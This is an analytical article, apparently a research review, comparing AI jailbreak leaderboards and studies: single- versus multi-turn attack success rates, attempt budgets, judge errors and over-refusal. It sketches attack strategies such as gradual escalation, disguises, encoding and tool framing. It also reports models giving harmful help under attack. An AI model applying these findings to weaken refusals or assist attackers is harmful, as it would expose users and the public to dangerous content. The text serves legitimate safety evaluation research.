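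That is a far wider spread than most percentage scores show, and cost has a clear practical meaning. An attack that works on most requests is worth more to an attacker than one that succeeds on a single request by luck. But the threshold counts only methods that work on at least three quarters of requests, so a model could still look expensive to break even if a patient user could get harmful help on almost any single request by changing tactics in response to its replies. FAR.AI's headline figures also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, a person with expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks by an order of magnitude.

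The launch post gives no separate cost for multi-turn attacks, and the score does not count refusals of harmless requests. FAR.AI held back some attacks and describes the ranking as a floor, so its claim that two models withstood attack applies only to the attacks it ran.

In a later FAR.AI study, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that this open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under one adversarial method. Its refusal rate on direct requests was therefore a poor guide to its robustness, even within a single exchange.

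### Averaging the two formats

Cisco's leaderboard gives single-turn and multi-turn resistance equal weight in a model's score, so its ranking can mislead a buyer who cares mainly about conversations.

Based on the rates in Cisco's study of closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 would have the highest combined score of the 15, at 93.3. GPT-5.4 resisted 97.26% of single-turn attacks and 75.32% of multi-turn ones, which gives a combined score of 86.3. Amazon Nova 2 Lite resisted 65.95% and 92.11%, which gives 79.0. GPT-5.4 therefore ranks seven points above Nova 2 Lite, although multi-turn attacks succeeded against it about three times as often. The combined score would mislead a company choosing between these two models for a customer-service chatbot, where users can keep talking. For an application that handles one message at a time, it would rank the more resistant model higher but understate that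 model's 31-point lead on single-turn attacks.

The average also leaves out over-refusal, so a program that refused every message would score 100.

F5 reports two separate scores, but neither is a conversation score in the sense used here. As F5 describes them, the first (CASI) covers common attacks meant to manipulate a model into producing harmful output, and the second (ARS, here short for Agentic Resistance Score) covers scenarios in which a model works through many steps as an agent. Those steps may come from the model's own work rather than from a user who keeps pressing after a refusal. F5 Labs ranked Claude Sonnet 5 first on CASI with 98.00, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 with 94.61 and Grok 4.7 High with 93.31.

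### What developers report

Developers have data that outside testers lack, including real conversations. OpenAI uses these conversations extensively, but its results are not easy to compare with each other.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes four kinds of test. In one, the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI uses fixed conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use and checks whether the model's final reply breaks the company's content policy. It chose cases that existing models were handling badly because its older standard tests had become relatively saturated. The scores are therefore meant to be lower than in ordinary use, and they don't estimate how often users receive unsafe replies.

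OpenAI took conversations that were broadly representative of recent traffic to GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply to each. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, even without the other safeguards around the model. This is about as realistic as a test with fixed earlier turns can be. However, the method tests only the last turn. The older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the results can't show whether GPT-5.4 Thinking would have let the conversation become more harmful.

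The third kind lets the conversation develop. Simulated users talk with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and each new message depends on what the model has said. OpenAI checks every reply and reports the share that comply with its policy. This catches failures in the middle of a conversation, which a test of the final reply would miss, but the percentage doesn't show how many conversations contain an unsafe reply. If 100 conversations have ten replies each and ten of the 1,000 replies are unsafe, the model scores 99% regardless of where those ten occur. They could be in ten different conversations, so that 10% of conversations contain an unsafe reply, or all in the same one, so that only 1% do. A rate of 99% per reply is therefore not comparable with a multi-turn ASR of 1%.

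The fourth test measures resistance to deliberate attacks. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced an older jailbreak benchmark with a harder multi-turn one, in which attackers probe, adapt and escalate. OpenAI reports the worst-case rate of successful defence. GPT-5.2 Thinking did much better on this test than GPT-5.1 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better again. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were also close in Cisco's multi-turn results, but there GPT-5.4 was marginally worse.

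OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreaks. The October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a multi-turn section but no static one. Dropping a test that models pass too easily is sensible if the aim is to find weaknesses, but readers can no longer compare the two formats for the same model to learn whether the easier test was a good guide to the harder one.

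Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 comes closer, because it reports suicide and self-harm results separately for risky single requests, harmless requests and conversations. A reader who saw only the single-turn results would think the model had almost nothing left to fix on this subject. The two formats use different rubrics, but separate figures are still much more informative than one average would be. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and these results may not apply to it.

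### Do the lists agree?

A strict comparison of rankings would need the same model versions on each list. The leading results described above come from different versions, so they allow only a loose comparison between developers.

The results agree fairly well at that level. On FAR.AI's list, the Anthropic and OpenAI models were far more expensive to break than those from Google and xAI, which makes Grok. In Cisco's study, every Claude and GPT model had a lower ASR than Gemini 3 Pro and both settings of Grok 4.1 Fast, on single prompts and in conversation. Gray Swan's November results also put OpenAI's models ahead of Google's. These tests used different attacks at different times, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one test's peculiarities.

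Grok fits less well. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of FAR.AI's four models to break, while Grok 4.7 High came third on F5's score for common attacks. xAI may have improved its safeguards between the two versions, or F5's attacks may be easier to resist. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because neither organisation's result covers both versions.

The lists also differ in what they test. Besides the model, a chat product may include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen messages and block dangerous ones. FAR.AI tests these classifiers along with the model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, presents the leaderboard as a comparison of the safeguards that developers ship. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally,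 without safety classifiers. This is a realistic test of what a motivated attacker could do, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifiers out. But it is a poor test of whether a closed model is better at refusing, because a classifier may have blocked some of the requests.

That difference was large for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested the model with different safeguards switched on (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the biological classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one biosecurity test. Every variant with full production safeguards refused them all. A leaderboard's refusal score on this test would therefore have depended on whether it tested the product or the early model alone. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused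 every request even without the classifiers.

This makes it harder to predict from a product's single-turn score how its model will behave in conversation. A classifier that detects a dangerous request in a single message may also detect it in the eighth message of a conversation, or it may miss a request spread over several harmless-looking messages. The single-turn score alone can't show which will happen, or whether the model would refuse if the classifier failed.

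## Is the same request more dangerous when it is spread over several turns?

The comparisons so far can't show whether the turns themselves weaken a model's refusals, because many of them changed the request along with the format. Cisco, for example, drew its single prompts from one collection and the goals for its conversations from another. In a paired design, researchers put the same harmful aim to a model once as a single prompt and once as a conversation. If the ASR is higher in conversation, a difference in subject can't be the reason.

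Studies that compare single-turn and multi-turn versions of a request differ in how much they keep the same between the two. Researchers can split the same text into several messages, put a harmless exchange before an unchanged request, or keep only the aim and write new prompts for each format. Keeping the wording the same isolates the effect of the turns better than rewriting does, but it also removes much of what makes conversation useful to an attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

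### The same words, whole or in pieces

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, wrote each harmful prompt both as a single message and as a series of messages, with almost identical text. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of them now old, and labelled the results for 382 prompts by hand. They disguised every attack because undisguised ones had almost never worked in early tests, so their results provide little evidence about direct requests.

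On average, the attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as single prompts and 24.1% of the time as conversations. That is a small difference, but the averages don't show whether the same requests succeeded in both formats. Here is an invented case with 100 requests and nearly the same averages:

| | Fails in conversation | Succeeds in conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails as a single prompt | 60 | 19 | 79 |
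| Succeeds as a single prompt | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Only five requests succeed in both formats, while 35 succeed in just one. Chance would produce about the same overlap if the two results were unrelated, since 21% of 24 is roughly five. With the same totals, the overlap could instead be 20, leaving one request that works only as a single prompt and four that work only in conversation. The averages would be identical, but the evidence for the item claim would be very different. As it is, 24% of the requests that fail as single prompts succeed in conversation, whereas only 5% would if the overlap were 20.

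Gibbs and colleagues counted the attacks that succeeded in only one format. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of successful attacks worked only in conversation, 8.3% worked only as a single prompt, and the other half worked both ways. A developer who tested Opus only with single prompts would have missed about four in ten of the attacks that worked. For GPT-3.5, by contrast, a third of successful attacks worked only as single prompts, and none worked only in conversation.

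These percentages are shares of a small number of successful prompts. With about 48 prompts per model, the figures for Opus fit a total of 12 successes or a small multiple of 12. If the total was 12, five prompts worked only in conversation and one worked only as a single prompt. If neither format had an advantage, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. If the total was 24, the split was ten to two, and chance would produce one at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

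Gibbs and colleagues also ran each prompt only once in each format, which is a problem because a model can reply differently to the same prompt each time. Suppose every request has an even chance of succeeding each time it is sent, and testers send each one twice in the same format. On average, half the requests will succeed exactly once and a quarter will succeed twice. So two-thirds of the requests that succeed at all will succeed in only one of the two runs, even though the format never changed.

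So even though half of the successes against Opus occurred in only one format, that alone isn't evidence that the format mattered. The lopsided results for both Opus and GPT-3.5 are better evidence, because random variation should produce about as many successes only in a single turn as only in a conversation. Running each format twice would have shown how much disagreement to expect from chance.

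Some of the attacks also failed because the model didn't understand them. Six of the eight models understood prompts less often when they were divided over several turns. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the whole prompts and 16.7% of the divided ones, so it may have looked safer in conversation partly because it understood fewer of the requests. For Opus, the figures were 93.5% and 87.1%.

Among attacks that the model understood, the ASR was 28.7% for single prompts and 36.1% for conversations, which widens the gap from about three points to seven. This comparison excludes different requests in each format, so it is no longer strictly paired. But Gibbs and colleagues also analyzed the requests that a model had understood in both formats, and the great majority of those that succeeded in only one format succeeded as conversations. Spreading a request over several turns therefore probably makes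 it somewhat more dangerous for a model that can follow it. Current models follow long conversations much better than GPT-3.5 did, so the three-point average may understate the effect for them.

The result was different when Gibbs and colleagues ran the attacks through separate filters, which used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to decide whether a message was harmful. Their own filter, using GPT-4, missed 14.1% of the attacks sent in one message and none of those spread over several turns. It wrongly flagged 2.1% of entirely harmless conversations and 35.7% of harmless conversations that contained alarming words. An existing filter, NeMo Guardrails, also caught every attack spread over several turns when it used GPT-4, but it wrongly flagged 96.1% of the entirely harmless conversations.

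A likely reason for the advantage on divided attacks is that a single flagged message blocked the whole attack, so an attack in several pieces had to pass several checks. Spreading a request over several messages can make each one look more innocent, but it also gives a filter more chances to catch the attack.

### A harmless opening before the same request

Researchers can also keep the wording of a request the same and change only what comes before it. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 harmful requests, each presented once on its own and once after the model had answered a harmless question on a related topic.

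They measured a signal inside the model instead of grading its replies. They averaged the model's internal activity on harmful prompts it had refused, did the same for harmful prompts it had answered, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of refusal. The signal counts as active when the model's internal activity on a new prompt leans in that direction on average across all layers.

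The signal was active for 186 of the 200 requests (93.0%) on their own and for 179 (89.5%) after the harmless opening. Most of the drop came from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark, where the rate fell from 94% to 88%. On JailbreakBench, it fell from 92% to 91%. Kwon and colleagues call the signal largely stable in this minimal setting, which seems fair.

Again, the totals don't show what happened to individual requests. A net loss of seven could mean that seven requests lost the signal, or that 17 lost it and ten gained it. An active signal also isn't the same as a refusal. The two were close when requests were sent on their own, since the model refused 96% of the MaliciousInstruct requests and 93% of the JailbreakBench ones, but they may not stay close after an opening exchange. An attacker would normally use earlier turns to set up a request, whereas this opening only added related context.

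### New prompts for the same aims

Gains are much larger when researchers write new prompts for each format, but that may be because the conversations contain better attacks. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six user turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims. For comparison, they used a different program to write single prompts for the same aims. The conversations had higher ASRs, and the difference grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm with the lowest single-turn ASRs, six-turn conversations raised the ASR by up to 44.8%.

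Song and colleagues don't specify whether the 44.8% increase in attack success rate (ASR) is in percentage points or relative. A category with a single-turn ASR of 20% would rise to 64.8% if they mean points, but only to 29.0% if they mean a relative increase. They probably mean points, because elsewhere they describe a result of 83.3% as 54.0% higher than one of 29.3%, which is correct only as a difference in points.

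The 44.8-point difference is a poor estimate of the effect of adding turns, because Song and colleagues didn't match the strength of the attacks. They used attacks that had worked to repeatedly retrain the programs that wrote the conversations. They also kept a newly written conversation only if it succeeded in at least three-quarters of its trials across several test models and judges. They don't describe any such selection for the single prompts.

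The choice of categories also inflates the figure. The five categories were those with the lowest single-turn ASRs, and some may have scored low partly by chance, which is unlikely to recur in the six-turn test. The "up to" figure is then the largest of the five gains. The trend by number of turns is also uncertain, because the two-turn and six-turn conversations cover different groups of aims.

The choice of judge could change the results by more than the reported gain. For the same conversations with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the attack success rate was 83.3% when Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, was the judge, and 26.6% when GPT-4o-mini was. Human reviewers agreed with Llama Guard much more often than with GPT-4o-mini on this model's replies, but Llama Guard also marked as harmful 60% of the replies they considered harmless.

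Song and colleagues also ran a smaller check on 50 new aims, comparing the original single prompts from a public dataset with newly written conversations of two lengths:

| Model | Single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Averaged over the three models, the ASR rises from 10.0% for single prompts to 17.5% for two to six turns, then falls to 16.5% for seven to ten. These gains are far smaller than 44.8 points and don't grow steadily with the number of turns. For DeepSeek, the ASR is just over 2 points higher with two to six turns than with single prompts.

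Even this check probably favours conversation as the more effective attack, because a program trained to attack models wrote the conversations, while the single prompts were in their original form. The longer conversations also matched the original requests less closely than the shorter ones did (0.783 against 0.832 on an automatic measure of similarity), so the request in some of them may have been slightly different.

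### Longer tasks with tools

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* compares refusal of the same requests after one exchange and over many steps of tool use. The harmful tasks come from AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that use tools. Refusal rates in the two formats differ by 6.3 points on average, but one model is unusual. The last column below shows the correlation between each model's refusal rates on individual requests in the two formats, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

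| Model | Refusal, one exchange | Refusal, many steps | Correlation across requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.9% | 69.7% | 0.803 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 69.0% | 61.9% | 0.887 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.5% | 65.9% | 0.896 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.2% | 57.6% | 0.894 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7% | 33.5% | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.6% | 19.9% | 0.618 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 31.6% | 0.490 |

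Without Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference falls to 3.8 points. The models rank in nearly the same order in both formats, with a ρ of about 0.95 even when Llama-3.1-8B is included. Results for individual requests are also similar, with a correlation of 0.817 across all the models. When each result is reduced to refused or not refused, the two formats agree 88.5% of the time. Chance should affect these figures less than it affected the results for Claude 3 Opus, because the researchers sampled each request repeatedly in the single-exchange test.

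This is the best support so far for the item claim, but only for a user who makes one request and doesn't follow up. The researchers also changed the prompt format and the available tools between the two tests, and they caution that the comparison isn't controlled. They counted a run as a refusal if it ended in one, so a model could have taken some harmful steps before refusing.

Giving a model tools affected refusal far more than giving it extra steps. The researchers gave eight models the same harmful tasks in a single exchange, once asking for a written answer without tools and once supplying tools with an instruction to use them. All eight refused less often with tools. The drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to about 84 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%.

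The models also ranked differently, with a rank correlation of only about 0.24 between refusal without tools and refusal with them. Some of the difference may come from grading, because a judge model assessed the written answers while a program checked for tool calls when tools were available. Still, how often a model refused in writing only weakly predicted how often it would refuse to act, even within a single exchange.

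### Turns, content and the attacker's choices

When researchers used fixed scripts and kept the text or the aim of the request the same, conversation typically added three to eight points to the attack success rate. In Cisco's study of open-weight models, the average rate was 51 points higher in conversation. The studies used different models and attacks, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. But the size of the difference suggests that most of Cisco's gap came from what the attacker asked for, how it phrased the request and how it adapted to the replies, and a smaller part from splitting the request into turns.

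Much of an attack's strength can also come from its content alone. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that some multi-turn attacks remained as effective or became more effective when condensed into one message. The largest gain was 17.5 points, but that figure compares the best of three condensed versions with a single conversation.

An attacker may need the conversation to discover what works, even if the finished attack would fit into one message. Repeatedly rewriting a single prompt can also reveal what works, as it did in the *MUSE* study. A single-turn test with a fixed list of prompts leaves out this search, and that omission probably matters more than the missing turns.

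## Can differences in test design produce a false reversal of rankings?

Two models may swap ranks between a single-turn and a multi-turn test because the tests differ in the number of tries allowed, the requests used or the way replies are judged, rather than because of the added turns. Some reversals may also be due to chance. Simple arithmetic on the published figures can check several of these explanations.

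### Extra tries

Suppose a model has a chance p of giving harmful help each time an attacker tries, and that the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

GPT-5.4 had an ASR of 2.74% on Cisco's single prompts and 24.68% in conversation. At the single-prompt rate, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed about 24% of the time. Extra tries alone could therefore produce a ninefold rise, even if the model's refusals never weakened during the conversation.

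The match could be a coincidence, because Cisco's conversations didn't repeat its single prompts. But the formula can also be solved for the number of independent tries that would turn each model's single-turn ASR into its multi-turn ASR. That number is about five for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, and between six and seven for Gemini 3 Pro. It is roughly the same for all six models even though their multi-turn ASRs range from 11% to 88%. However, it is only two for Grok with reasoning and little more than one for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano.

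If each model had a single p for every request, extra tries would raise ASRs without changing their order, since the formula always gives a higher result for a higher p. Real models are more vulnerable to some requests than to others, and this can change the order. Imagine that model A always gives harmful help on 5% of requests and never on the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of giving it on every request:

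| Tries per request | ASR of model A | ASR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 5% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 5% | 63.6% |

B is safer against an attacker with one try but much less safe against an attacker with ten. That difference matters in practice, but it comes from the number of tries, not from conversation. A study that allowed one try per single prompt and ten per conversation would find a ranking reversal and could easily mistakenly attribute it to the multi-turn format.

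In real models, too, two sampling settings that look equally safe on one try can differ a lot over many tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models 49 times each, at many different sampling settings, which control how random the replies are. The average ASR on one try stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

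Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out how fast ASR should grow when the chance of success varies between requests. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of tries N, the ASR is then approximately

1 − C × N^(−α)

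where C is a constant and α depends on how many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. If α is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. If α is 0.25, the attacker needs 16 times as many.

In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered the letters of a prompt did worse than a trained attack program on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, the simple attack had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained one on 75.2%. This reversal is between attacks, but the same mathematics applies to comparisons between models. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate (ASR) after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Benchmarks could therefore report how quickly each model's ASR grows without running thousands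 of tries.

Extra attempts may not explain every gap between single-turn and multi-turn results. Song and colleagues allowed one attempt in each format, and multi-turn attacks still succeeded more often, though this could be due to how the researchers selected the conversations.

### Why did the Nova models improve?

Giving an attacker more tries at the same requests cannot lower the share of requests that succeed. Yet the attack success rates of all three Amazon Nova models were 26 to 35 percentage points lower in Cisco's multi-turn test than in its single-turn test, so the two tests must have differed in more than the number of tries.

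The choice of single prompts could produce a false reversal. Conley and Chang deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and a few kinds of disguise were especially effective. One kind, which they call "Imposter AI", succeeded 37.5% of the time across the 15 models. If the Nova models were unusually weak against such disguises and the conversations rarely used them, the models would look safer in conversation without being any better at resisting a persistent user. Conley and Chang didn't test this.

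Another possible explanation is that Cisco counted attacks rather than conversations. Each model faced about 466 attacks across only 97 conversations. Nova 2 Lite's rate of 7.89% corresponds to about 37 successful attacks. If each occurred in a different conversation, 38% of conversations contained a success, more than the model's single-turn ASR of 34%. If the successes were concentrated in a few conversations, the share could be as low as 8%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the range is 11% to 54%. Counting by conversation could therefore remove Nova 2 Lite's apparent improvement or change which model ranks safest.

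### How many reversals survive sampling error?

The bunching of attacks also affects how precise the results are. For an ASR of p measured on n independent attempts, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). An ASR of 11% has a margin of about 3 points if all 466 attacks are independent, but about 6 points if each of the 97 conversations counts once. The right figure is probably in between, because attacks within a conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. Conley and Chang warn that their margins may be too narrow.

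The wider margin is too large to separate the eight models with the lowest multi-turn ASRs, which range from 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite to 16.20% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even with the narrower margin, Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 could be due to chance.

Twenty-six pairs of closed models change order between Cisco's formats. By the same test, the difference is larger than sampling error in both formats for 19 of these pairs if attacks are independent, and for 14 if each conversation counts once. Five of those 14 only just pass, including all four that pair a small GPT-5.4 model (Mini or Nano) with a larger GPT model. Eight of the nine clearer reversals involve a Nova model, and the other is between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok with reasoning.

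Chance doesn't explain the reversals, but the most secure ones depend heavily on the three models whose results give the strongest reason to doubt that the two tests are comparable. The evidence that conversation itself reorders models is therefore weaker than the raw count of 26 suggests.

These margins account for the limited sample of attacks, but not fully for changes in a model's behaviour when testers repeat the same prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared five runs of each harmful prompt. Even with the randomness setting at zero, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, did not get the same result every time. At a setting of 1, this rose to between 12% and 24%. Some of the changes came from the judge rather than the model, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in a model's total. Researchers rarely do even basic statistical checks. *A methodological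 analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 papers on language model safety and found that only four used statistical methods to analyse their ASRs more closely.

### Scores too close to perfect

Sampling error is a particular problem when models refuse almost everything. If two models have true ASRs of 0.5% and 1% on direct requests, a test with 200 requests would on average find one success against the first and two against the second. It would rank them correctly only about 60% of the time, with ties and wrong rankings each occurring about a fifth of the time. Telling the two apart reliably would take more than 4,000 requests per model.

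In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), 11 of the 22 models in the results table gave no harmful help at all on XSTest, so the test cannot rank those 11 against each other. Their true ASRs may still be above zero. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts, and a model with a true ASR of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. With ten independent tries per request, that model's ASR would rise to 14%. Two models that tie at zero could therefore have quite different ASRs in a longer test, with no real reversal between them.

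A test can also hide differences between models because its attack is too weak. Machado and colleagues tested seven small open models with an attack that encodes the request. With one extra instruction in the prompt, the attack success rates ranged from under 2% to 96%. Without that instruction, all seven were below 1%, which leaves almost no basis for ranking the models, although the requests and the encoding were the same.

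Near-perfect scores also reduce the rank correlation between formats, even when the models' underlying order is the same in both. A weak correlation is then evidence that the single-turn test is too easy, but it is little help in determining whether resisting single prompts and resisting in conversation are different abilities.

### Judges that disagree

Al Hasan and Biswas also had two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, judge the same replies. The over-refusal rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.990, but the harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful-compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. The verdicts differed mainly on replies that gave indirect help or mixed help with disclaimers.

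Scores near zero may again explain part of that low correlation, because small disagreements there can change the ranking. It is also easier to recognise a refusal than to decide whether a reply is harmful, so refusal rates are easier to reproduce than ASRs, although ASRs come closer to measuring the danger.

Using the same judge for every model doesn't solve the problem. If the true ASR is a, the measured ASR will on average be

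(detection rate × a) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − a))

where the detection rate is the share of harmful replies the judge catches and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 76% of harmful replies from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, the measured ASR is 46%. If the corresponding rates for the second system are 90% and 30%, it is 60%. The systems are equally safe, but the second looks 14 points worse because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies.

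False alarms also build up as the judge checks more replies. Suppose a model never gives harmful help and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If the errors are independent, the measured ASR will be 1% after one reply, nearly 10% after ten and about 40% after 50. A multi-turn test that checks every reply could therefore show a large rise in ASR even though the model never gave harmful help.

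*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that errors by automated judges are a serious problem in practice. People reviewed 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful. All were replies to harmful requests, and most were produced under attack. The reviewers considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack.

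These results probably understate how well judges perform in ordinary use, because the sample left out the many clear refusals that the first judge had correctly passed. The human labelers also counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, so a stricter standard would have made the share of harmful replies even lower.

### Changing one part of a test at a time

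Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested the effects of attempt budgets and judges directly. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench requests. In one condition, each attack kept its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the model. In the other, every attack had at most ten exchanges and could not restart. They also compared each attack's usual judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed. These are the ASRs for Llama-3-8B:

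| Type of attack | Original budget, usual judge | Small budget, usual judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps towards compliance | 93.1% | 88.7% | 25.2% | 22.6% |
| Pre-planned chain of messages | 83.7% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 34.6% |
| Planning by several AI agents | 76.6% | 45.3% | 59.5% | 39.0% |
| Gradual escalation | 61.0% | 57.9% | 52.8% | 45.9% |
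| Indirect approach through related topics | 52.2% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 18.9% |

The most successful attack in the first column becomes the least successful when three judges have to agree, even though the conversations are the same. Gradual escalation rises from fourth to first when all the attacks get the same number of exchanges and are judged the same way. So a claim that one attack is stronger than another can depend almost entirely on how many exchanges each had and who judged the results.

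The ranking of the models was more stable than the ranking of the attacks. Of the four models Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-5 had the lowest ASR under every attack, budget and judging rule, while the order of the other three varied. A large difference in robustness can therefore persist even when changes in test design completely reorder the attacks, but smaller differences may not.

The researchers then swapped parts of the attacks while holding the rest constant. The method for writing each message made the most difference, while the rules for rewriting failed messages and deciding when to retry mattered less. Repeated runs of one fixed strategy, with some random variation, eventually did about as well as a set of different strategies prepared in advance. Some of the apparent benefit of using many strategies may therefore come from having many tries.

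In a larger comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran gradual escalation and the multi-agent attack on 21 models with controlled budgets and the same judge. Based on their figures, the rank correlation (ρ) between the two attacks is about 0.87. Since even two conversational attacks on the same requests don't agree perfectly, a single-turn test shouldn't need a correlation of 1 with multi-turn results to count as a good predictor. But the correlations between Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn results are roughly 0.5 and 0.6, well below 0.87, so changing both the format and the prompts seems to reduce agreement more than changing the conversational attack does.

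The *MUSE* results suggest that rankings can also reverse between two multi-turn tests. Under the multi-agent attack, the attack success rate was 23% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 40% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Under a combination of the two attacks, it rose to 65% for Flash but only 52% for Plus. Both differences are larger than sampling error.

### Are small models safer, or less capable?

Several of the models that did unexpectedly well in Cisco's conversations are small: Gemma-3-1B, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, and Nova 2 Lite. Small models may sometimes lose track of a long exchange or fail to produce harmful help good enough to count as a successful attack. In that case, limited ability would explain their low ASRs, and the models could become more dangerous if developers made them more capable without improving their refusals.

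Two of Gemma's four reversals, against GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-4, are larger than sampling error if Cisco divided its conversations evenly. But Cisco didn't check whether Gemma could carry out harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty, so its results can't distinguish resisting harmful requests from being unable to carry them out.

Being small does not generally seem to protect models in conversation. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested include eight pairs of related models that differ in size, each tested with three attacks. The smaller model had the lower ASR in 12 of the 24 comparisons. Llama 3 8B was harder to attack than the 70B version under all three attacks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was harder to attack than Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 3 and Nemotron 3, the smaller model was easier to attack every time.

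This counts against a general rule that small models look safer in conversation. It is less informative about Gemma-3-1B, because the smallest models in these pairs have about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Gemma's roughly one billion. Some pairs also differ in more than size. For example, Sonnet ran with reasoning and Haiku ran without it.

Machado and colleagues found that encoding the requests lowered the ASR of a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model from 20% to 11.7%. This seems to fit the hypothesis, since the ASR would fall if the model had trouble reading the encoded requests. But size alone can't explain the fall, because the same encoding raised the ASR of another Zephyr model, which had the same size and base model but different later training, from 80.4% to 96.2%.

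A better test would give each model a harmless task that needs the same skills as the harmful one, over the same number of turns, and compare ASRs only where the model can do the harmless version. The choice of judge would matter too, because a judge that counts any attempt to comply would record a success even when a small model's answer was useless, while one that requires usable instructions would not. If small models looked more robust only under the stricter judge, that would be good evidence that they had tried to comply but lacked the skill to give useful answers.

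## Do models that refuse more harmless requests resist attacks better?

Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, may be a side effect of caution that also makes a model more robust, since a model that refuses anything borderline should also refuse more disguised harmful requests. But frequent over-refusal may instead mean that the model is bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, in which case the extra refusals inconvenience ordinary users and do little to stop attackers.

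### Lower the threshold, or separate the requests better?

We can think of a model as giving each request a suspicion score and refusing any request that scores above a threshold. Harmful requests usually score higher than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. Harmless requests that score above the threshold are over-refusals, and harmful requests that score below it get answered.

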